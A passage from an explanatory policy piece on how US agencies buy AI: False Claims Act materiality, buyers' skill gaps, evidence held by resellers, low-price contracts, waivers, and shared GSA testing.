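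No public case seems to have applied the act to a frontier model's safety claim, but a cybersecurity case comes close. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech and its research corporation gave the Defense Department a security score of 98 for a "fictitious" environment, not for any system that would handle the protected data. The research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025, and no court ruled on the allegations.

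The false statement also has to be *material*, meaning important enough to affect the decision to pay. Vought tells agencies to identify the memo's disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment. That label helps show materiality, but the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* (2016) that it doesn't settle the question. If the government knows a requirement has been broken and regularly pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that keeps paying in full after its own test has failed may therefore weaken a later fraud case.

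### Where buyers fall short

Many public bodies don't have the staff to run or judge these tests. In a survey that Britain's National Audit Office published in 2024, 70% of the government bodies that responded said skills were a barrier to adopting AI. Better contract terms also can't help with a tool that no contracting officer has reviewed. Researchers led by Nari Johnson interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI outside the normal procurement process.

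A buyer may also accept evidence without reading it. New York State's comptroller reported in 2023 that New York City's police relied on face recognition that NIST had evaluated, but hadn't reviewed NIST's results or decided what accuracy they would accept. This audit predates the federal rules on model cards, and no audit seems to have checked whether agencies read the cards they now collect. An agency could show that it read a card by filing a one-page note with it, listing the claims the agency relied on and the evidence it couldn't find.

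Evidence is harder to get from resellers because the developer holds it. Agencies often buy models through cloud platforms and software integrators, and Vought concedes that the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* warned that GSA's first draft made sellers responsible for AI providers they had no realistic way to compel. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final clause lets a seller demonstrate compliance through subcontractors' attestations and its own documented checks. That is fairer to the seller, but the agency may receive only assurances and no test records.

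Agencies have limited bargaining power when only a few companies make the best models. GSA narrowed its clause between drafts in response to sellers' objections, and one industry group told Will that parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of the public market. Low prices also weaken the remedies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1, and withholding 20% of that would not deter a seller from making a false claim. A contract at such a price should instead require the seller to pay a fixed sum for a false claim or to pay for a replacement.

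Exceptions also reduce the rules' reach. GSA's contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so older purchases may lack it for years. A separate budget office memo lets agencies waive the minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, though they must publish each waiver with a justification, according to National Law Review. Agencies should also publish a justification when they excuse a seller from supplying evidence, so that other buyers can see which claims nobody has checked.

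Agencies could ease several of these problems by sharing the work. Under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, agencies can already reuse one security review instead of each doing their own. GSA could test the most widely sold configurations once and give every agency the results and the run records. An agency that added its own tools would still have to test those, but it would already have evidence about the product it was buying. GSA could also negotiate for the developer's records on behalf of all agencies.
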